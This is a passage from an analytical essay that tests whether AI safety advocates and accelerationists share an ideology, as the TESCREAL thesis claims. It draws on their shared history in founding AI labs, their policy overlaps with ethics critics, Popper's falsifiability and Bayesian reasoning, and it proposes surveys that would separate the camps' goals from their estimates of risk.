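If the laboratories are excluded, almost no agreement on chips remains, and the agreement on permits rests on one clear example from the safety side. The camps' agreement on the AGI project is mainly opposition to it, accelerationists because they fear the state and safety advocates because they fear war or a loss of control.

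Torres could fairly object to this test, because the laboratories are some of Torres's best evidence. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), an essay by Torres, argues that people who fear AGI have done more than anyone else to speed it up. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century. He also invested early in DeepMind, gave Anthropic $25 million and led a $124 million funding round for it. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference on AGI, with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then asked Thiel for money, and Thiel's $1.85 million helped start DeepMind.

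This is better evidence of a connection than anything in the four policy disputes, because it shows that safety advocates helped to start the race and knew some of its other backers very well. But Torres also gives a reason for joining the race that does not depend on a shared goal. Many of them believed that somebody would eventually build AGI, and preferred to do it themselves.

### Safety advocates and AI ethics critics

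Safety advocates have also agreed on policy with AI ethics critics, who concentrate on AI's present harms. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, name six areas where the interests of the two groups overlap:

- more AI expertise in government
- better ways to measure what AI systems can do
- independent audits of AI companies
- a public system for tracking incidents
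- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management
- clear liability for harm

Arnold and Toner were trying to build a coalition, so some of these are hopes rather than a record of joint work. But they report that both groups had already called for independent audits and seemed to agree broadly that developers should pay for the damage that unreasonably dangerous AI causes. Licensing is a weaker example, because Deborah Raji, who researches AI's present harms, thought it would entrench the leading companies.

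By a simple count, then, safety advocates have at least as much in common with ethics critics as with accelerationists. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the same heading, "The Enemy". Yet nobody concludes from this that Yudkowsky and Gebru share an ideology, and the ethics critics would strongly reject the idea.

Their objections to the ideology of AI safety are severe. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between the two fields, reports the charge that elites worry about extinction because other AI harms are unlikely to reach them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes the assumption that AGI is just over the horizon and argues that it distorts debates about AI's effects on society. In November 2026, two years after Arnold and Toner's appeal, *Whose Safety?* still traced AI safety to eugenics and to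 "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies". The two fields could evidently agree about audits without sharing an ideology.

A defender of the thesis can reply that historical ties and similar writings link the safety camp to accelerationists, while no comparable evidence links it to the ethics critics. That is true, but then the support for the thesis comes from the history and the writings, and the policy agreements add very little.

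### A claim about ultimate goals

Torres could accept nearly all of this, because the thesis concerns the future that people ultimately want, and people who want the same future may still argue bitterly about whether the way there is safe. Religion News Service quotes Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, comparing the camps' disputes to skirmishes between "sects or denominations". Ozy Brennan, who rejects the TESCREAL label, made a similar comparison: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran."

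Members of both camps have acknowledged the resemblance. In a 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres quotes Verdon as saying that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things". When a Twitter user asked what to call people who were e/acc about everything except AI-enabled warfare, nuclear weapons and a few other dangers, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute answered "doomer". These remarks are partly jokes and partly public relations, but people rarely joke like this about opponents they have nothing in common with.

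Both camps also mostly assume that somebody should build AGI one day. In the Forum poll, only 13 per cent of voters, about five people, said that nobody ever should. Even Yudkowsky still hopes for a future among the stars. To an ethics critic who thinks the whole project is misguided, an argument between "now" and "later" can easily look minor. (Tegmark, who prefers AI tools that people can control, is a partial exception.)

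In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, describes two factions of one "AGI religion", both of which think that AGI is coming soon and that they must control it themselves. Her description fits the leaders of the laboratories better than it fits either camp as a whole. Many accelerationists want to publish models so that nobody controls them, and pause campaigners want nobody to build AGI for now.

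Wanting AGI is also weak evidence of a cosmic philosophy, since the commission that proposed the government project wanted it in order to beat China. Supporting the thesis would require evidence that the two camps want AGI for similar purposes, and that those purposes are unusual enough to distinguish the camps from a senator or a general.

### What would test the thesis

If the thesis explains agreement by a common goal and disagreement as a quarrel among people who share it, policy disputes may be unable to test it. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) describes a similar problem with the psychology of his day. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Sigmund Freud's theory could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. Alfred Adler's could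 explain both by feelings of inferiority. Admirers saw this ability to fit every case as the theories' great strength, but Popper came to see it as their weakness. By contrast, measurements of starlight during an eclipse could have proved Albert Einstein's theory of gravity wrong.

Bayes' rule also implies that a defender who counts agreement as evidence for the thesis must count disagreement as evidence against it. Suppose a defender responds to the fight over chip sales by saying that quarrels over means are to be expected, and lowers the probability of agreement under the thesis from 0.7 to 0.6, the same as without the thesis. Agreement is then equally likely whether or not the thesis is true, so neither the fight nor the agreement is evidence about it.

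The thesis still has substance. Popper thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. Gebru and Torres also make historical claims that anyone can check against old mailing lists, grants and company records, and those claims have held up fairly well. The objection applies only to using votes and lobbying as evidence of what people want for the next million years.

Better tests would separate people's goals from their estimates of risk. In the 2023 essay, Torres predicts that the two camps would get along beautifully if they agreed on how dangerous AGI is. A survey could ask members of both camps what they would want if somebody proved AGI was safe. If nearly all the safety advocates wanted companies to build it as fast as possible, and wanted it for space settlement and digital minds, that would support Torres. If many still wanted to keep it out of most of human life, Torres's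 account would need revising. The survey should also include China hawks, ethics critics and ordinary voters, because many of them might also want a perfectly safe machine that cures cancer.

Another good question is whether humans should stay in control. Qureshi, who hosts interviews about AI, says people in the field cannot even agree on that. An early e/acc website declared that the movement had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Torres thinks many safety advocates would also accept humanity being replaced, and Jacobin (2025) reports Torres's similar claim about many Silicon Valley leaders. Brennan strongly disagrees about Yudkowsky, whom Brennan calls one of the most "anti-death" people they have met. The dispute partly depends on whether an uploaded copy of a person is still that person. It would therefore be useful to ask both camps about machines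 that inherit nothing from any particular human. If both would be content to see such machines take over, the thesis would gain strong support. If accelerationists welcomed the takeover and safety advocates called it a catastrophe, the camps would disagree about the goal itself.

People who change their minds about the risk provide a third kind of evidence. Yudkowsky first wanted to accelerate AI and later wanted to stop it, but he kept his transhumanist hopes. If most people who switch camps in either direction keep their hopes for the future and change only their timetable, the camps probably do share an ideology. One case is not enough to tell, especially since Torres selected it as an example.

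Agreement on a single policy could still be strong evidence for the thesis if the policy were strange enough, such as a bill to give legal rights to uploaded minds or to reserve other solar systems for settlement by digital people. China hawks, chip companies and trade unions would have little reason to care about such a bill, so support from both camps would be much stronger evidence than all their agreement about chips and power lines. If that support had a probability of 0.5 under the thesis and 0.05 without it, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and a 30 per cent belief in the thesis would rise to 81 per cent.
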